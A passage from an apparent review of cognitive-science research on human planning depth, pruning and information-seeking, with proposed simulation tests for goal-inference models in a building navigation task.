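The study is relevant to goal inference because Collins and colleagues also asked 314 other people to watch these games and predict the next move. The one-step model also came closest to these predictions, while the deep model was further off than random guessing. People seem to expect beginners to plan only a little way ahead, and they seem to be right. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning depth, because the deep model also scored boards in a more sophisticated way. The one-step model's advantage shrank late in a game, when fewer moves were left to consider, and the one-step model did badly on games in which completing a line loses.

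*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports that people plan further ahead with practice in one game, four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. Its model grows a search tree along the most promising line of play, drops moves that look bad, and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. The model predicted 41% of the moves in games between 40 participants, and the squares it searched correlated with where people looked (0.54). Thirty other players gained about 90 points over five sessions on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Deeper planning accounted for an estimated 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46.

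The fitted search depth was four to six moves, more than players tend to report. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that their model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, so the figure may overstate how far ahead people look. More thinking time increased the fitted depth without improving play, apparently because players with the longest time limit overlooked more.

People can also adjust how far ahead they plan from one problem to the next. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave 65 people 90 puzzles on their phones. Players had 60 seconds per puzzle to find a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing any point twice. Some puzzles can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others require planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each player's path before the first correction with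 the paths of eight planners that differed only in planning depth. For every group of puzzles, the planner that most often matched best was the one with the minimum depth needed to solve them.

Part of that match follows from the puzzles themselves, because a planner below the minimum depth can't finish them and most participants could. But the result is still informative, because people didn't resemble the deeper planners either. A gem is a subgoal that may lie several moves away, so "eight gems" and "five moves" can't be compared directly. Eluchans and colleagues don't claim that people use their algorithm. Participants could also see everything in the puzzles from the start.

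Two further findings from the puzzles don't fit standard planners. First, a planner that sometimes picks its next step completely at random fitted people better than a softmax planner in all the problems. The best-fitting amount of randomness also rose with the required depth, so an observer could easily conclude that a person was careless when the problem was hard. Second, people favoured well-connected points on the grid over the shortest route, perhaps to keep their options open. Of seven ways to predict which points people would pass through, the shortest path was the worst.

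How the model handles steps beyond its search depth also matters. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) propose in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* that people simulate a few steps and then rely on habitual values for whatever comes later. The number of steps depends on a trade-off between speed and accuracy. On this view, someone who knows the building may need to look only as far as the next junction.

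### What people leave out of the search

People don't seem to prune the way most programs do. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved among six boxes on a screen. Each box offered two possible moves, and every move brought a gain or a loss. The volunteers had to plan sequences of two to eight moves to get the highest total. Some of the best sequences went through a large loss to reach a gain of 140.

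A model that searched the whole tree predicted 77% of choices, while the best model predicted 91%. The best model had separate probabilities of breaking off the search, or pruning, after an ordinary move and after a large loss. For 40 of the 46 participants, pruning was more likely after a large loss. The size of the large loss differed between three groups. With a loss of 140, pruning cost participants nothing, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. With a loss of 70, pruning cost them money, but they pruned just as much. Participants also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not explain the pruning.

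The best model also included an attraction to boxes that had yielded high rewards before. With one move left, about 40% of choices from a certain box went to a neighbouring box that had often led to the large gain, even though no moves would remain to collect it and the other move yielded more. No setting of search depth or precision describes this well, because almost no planning is needed with one move left.

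Sophisticated inference prunes branches whose probability falls below a threshold, so it would prune different branches from a person who stops thinking ahead when they reach something very unpleasant. Suppose a steep staircase on the way to room 3 feels as bad as eight extra steps but saves twelve. A planner that prunes by probability keeps the staircase, because nothing about it is uncertain. The person never considers what lies beyond the stairs and takes the long way round. An observer who assumed the person pruned by probability would see them pass the stairs and start to doubt that they want the object in room 3.

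### Do people value information for its own sake?

Directed exploration means choosing an option because it is uncertain, rather than by chance. *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) notes that only some studies have found it in people, which is weaker evidence than the theory might suggest. The evidence is strongest for eye movements, which probably serve mainly to gather information.

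Gijsen and colleagues compared active inference with a standard reinforcement-learning model on four existing datasets. In the two-step task, a first choice leads to one of two second stages, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A second choice then leads to a reward or no reward. The chances of reward drift over time, so it can be useful to check an option that hasn't been tried recently. The reinforcement-learning model combines habit with planning and has no bonus for information.

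| Data set | People | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | Active inference, clearly |
| Spaceship | 21 | Active inference, clearly |
| Online | 197 | Depends on the statistical criterion |
| Electric shocks | 36 | Depends on the statistical criterion |

The active-inference model clearly outperformed the reinforcement-learning model on data from 45 of the 278 people. These 45 took part in two experiments that gave unusually thorough instructions, and they showed more signs of planning than the other participants. In the two experiments, the advantage of active inference correlated strongly with signs of planning (0.71 and 0.63) and more weakly with the fitted weight on information. The active-inference model also learned whole probability distributions where the reinforcement-learning model learned single values, which seems to have helped. About half of all participants were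 sensitive to information gain, but the active-inference model only partly reproduced their exploration. On the other two data sets, the reinforcement-learning model captured people's tendency to repeat a rewarded choice, which the active-inference model missed.

In a newer experiment, reported in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, 25 people collected apples over 120 rounds. A safe path always gave 6. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, averaging 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one, and the context changed at random. In some rounds, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context, and they usually did. Active inference fitted their choices better than two basic reinforcement-learning models did, but the experiment doesn't show why.

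Paying the ranger is also the best way to collect apples. Someone who knows the averages earns 6 apples per round without asking. If they ask, they can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, which earns an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying. A reward-only planner that had learned the odds would therefore ask too. If the price were two apples, the average would drop to 5.8 and the planner would stop asking. Anyone who kept paying that price after learning the odds would be showing an interest in the information itself. In the actual experiment, participants occasionally took the risky path in the bad context even in late rounds. This might be curiosity, but the fitted model didn't predict it, and the researchers suggest that people may have been refreshing a fading memory of the odds.

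These comparisons support planners that learn about uncertainty and act on it. They are much weaker evidence for preferring expected free energy to a reward-only objective when planning over belief states, because neither study included a reward-only planner of this kind for comparison.

### Could the approximation be the better model?

If people plan with shortcuts, an exact planner may be the wrong reference for either standard. A more general argument leads to the same conclusion without any data on behaviour:

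1. Planning is something the brain computes, with limited time and a limited number of neurons.
2. If a computation takes exponentially longer as the situation grows, no brain can carry it out except in small situations. Whatever people compute in everyday life must therefore be tractable. Iris van Rooij calls this the tractable cognition thesis.
3. Finding the best plan under partial observability is intractable in general, and minimising expected free energy over beliefs is no easier.
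4. People nevertheless plan, often within seconds, in situations that are far from small.
5. An exact planner therefore can't be a correct general account of how people plan. The correct account must be a tractable computation, and it may be one that modellers now regard as a mere approximation.

The third premise rests on the worst-case results described earlier, but people may mostly face easier situations, such as the 100-cell building. Van Rooij's thesis allows for this, since a computation that is intractable in general can be tractable when certain quantities stay small. A defender of the exact planner could argue that people plan exactly in those cases, but would then have to identify the quantities and show that they stay small in daily life.

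The fourth premise is true only if "plan" doesn't mean "find the best plan". *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* notes that games in which players try to get several pieces in a row are PSPACE-complete. People play these games without solving them, which supports the conclusion. The Intuitive Gamer also supports it, because it predicts beginners better than the deeper model does while examining about 500 times fewer boards.

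However, the argument implies only that the right model is tractable, and many wrong models are tractable too. Engineers choose approximations to make computation easier. For example, making actions independent of states simplifies an optimisation problem, and in the Reactivity Maze it produced an agent that could read a cue but not use it. The deep agent that moved down nearly every time was also quick to run once trained, but neither result is evidence about how people behave.

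Computers and brains also differ in which computations they can do easily, so a low operation count on a computer is poor evidence that people use the same method. A laptop can fill in the building's whole table of belief values exactly in well under a second, which nobody standing in the corridor could do. But people may be able to take in the gist of a map at a glance and judge from it how much planning a route will need, which is one explanation Eluchans and colleagues offer for their results.

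The objection seems right, but tractability can still rule out a model as a general account of human planning. Choosing among the remaining models requires behavioural data. Pruning by probability, by large losses and by how bad a position looks all take little computation, but they predict different routes. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* looks for what an interpretable planning model is missing by comparing it with a neural network that predicts people's moves, then testing mechanisms that might account for the difference.

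### A test for each feature

The modeller can set a short task in the building for each of the four features of human planning listed at the start. The modeller runs both the full planner and the one that uses less computation on every task, and tests people too if possible.

| Feature | Task | Expected behaviour | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detours to gain information | Start from the same cell with an actor who knows the right room and one who has no idea | Only the uncertain actor goes to the noticeboard | Both go, or neither does |
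| Plans that depend on what the actor finds | Raise the cost of trying a wrong room from 2 steps to 8 | The actor reads the board more often, then goes to the room it names | The number of detours stays the same, or the actor reads the board and ignores it |
| Action on false beliefs | Tell the actor that the object is in room 3, then move it to room 2 | The actor walks to room 3, finds it empty and looks elsewhere | The actor heads straight for room 2, or keeps going back to room 3 |
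| Limited and variable depth | Use some layouts where the obvious route works and others where it fails after two, four or eight steps | The actor looks further ahead where the layout demands it, with more mistakes on the harder layouts | Every layout is equally easy, or the actor always fails beyond the same depth |

With 8 steps per wrong room, the 6-step detour to the board saves time, as in the earlier calculation. With 2 steps per wrong room, guessing adds only 3 steps on average, so the detour wastes time. The second test works because an actor that scores fixed sequences doesn't respond to this difference. It makes the same blind guesses whether or not it visits the board. Its expected number of steps in wrong rooms is therefore the same either way, so raising the number of steps per wrong room doesn't change its choice.

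A hundred simulated walks per task are enough to distinguish a planner that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 12% of the time, but distinguishing 95% from 98% takes about 600 walks with each planner.

The same walks can test whether the two planners produce matching inferences. The modeller hides the actor's goal, gives each walk to one observer with the full planner and another with the cheaper one, and compares their posteriors move by move. The false-belief task is the most revealing. While the actor is walking to room 3, an observer should still consider it possible that the actor wants the object now in room 2. If the cheaper planner can no longer represent false beliefs, its observer will become nearly certain of the wrong goal before the actor opens the door.

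The depth test has to compare the lower-compute planner with people, because a full planner with a long horizon should find every layout easy. A lower-compute planner that makes more mistakes than the full one may be closer to people, if it makes them in the same places. One more layout can check this by including a route with a large early penalty and even larger savings later. If people avoid that route and the lower-compute planner takes it, people and the planner are leaving out different parts of the search.
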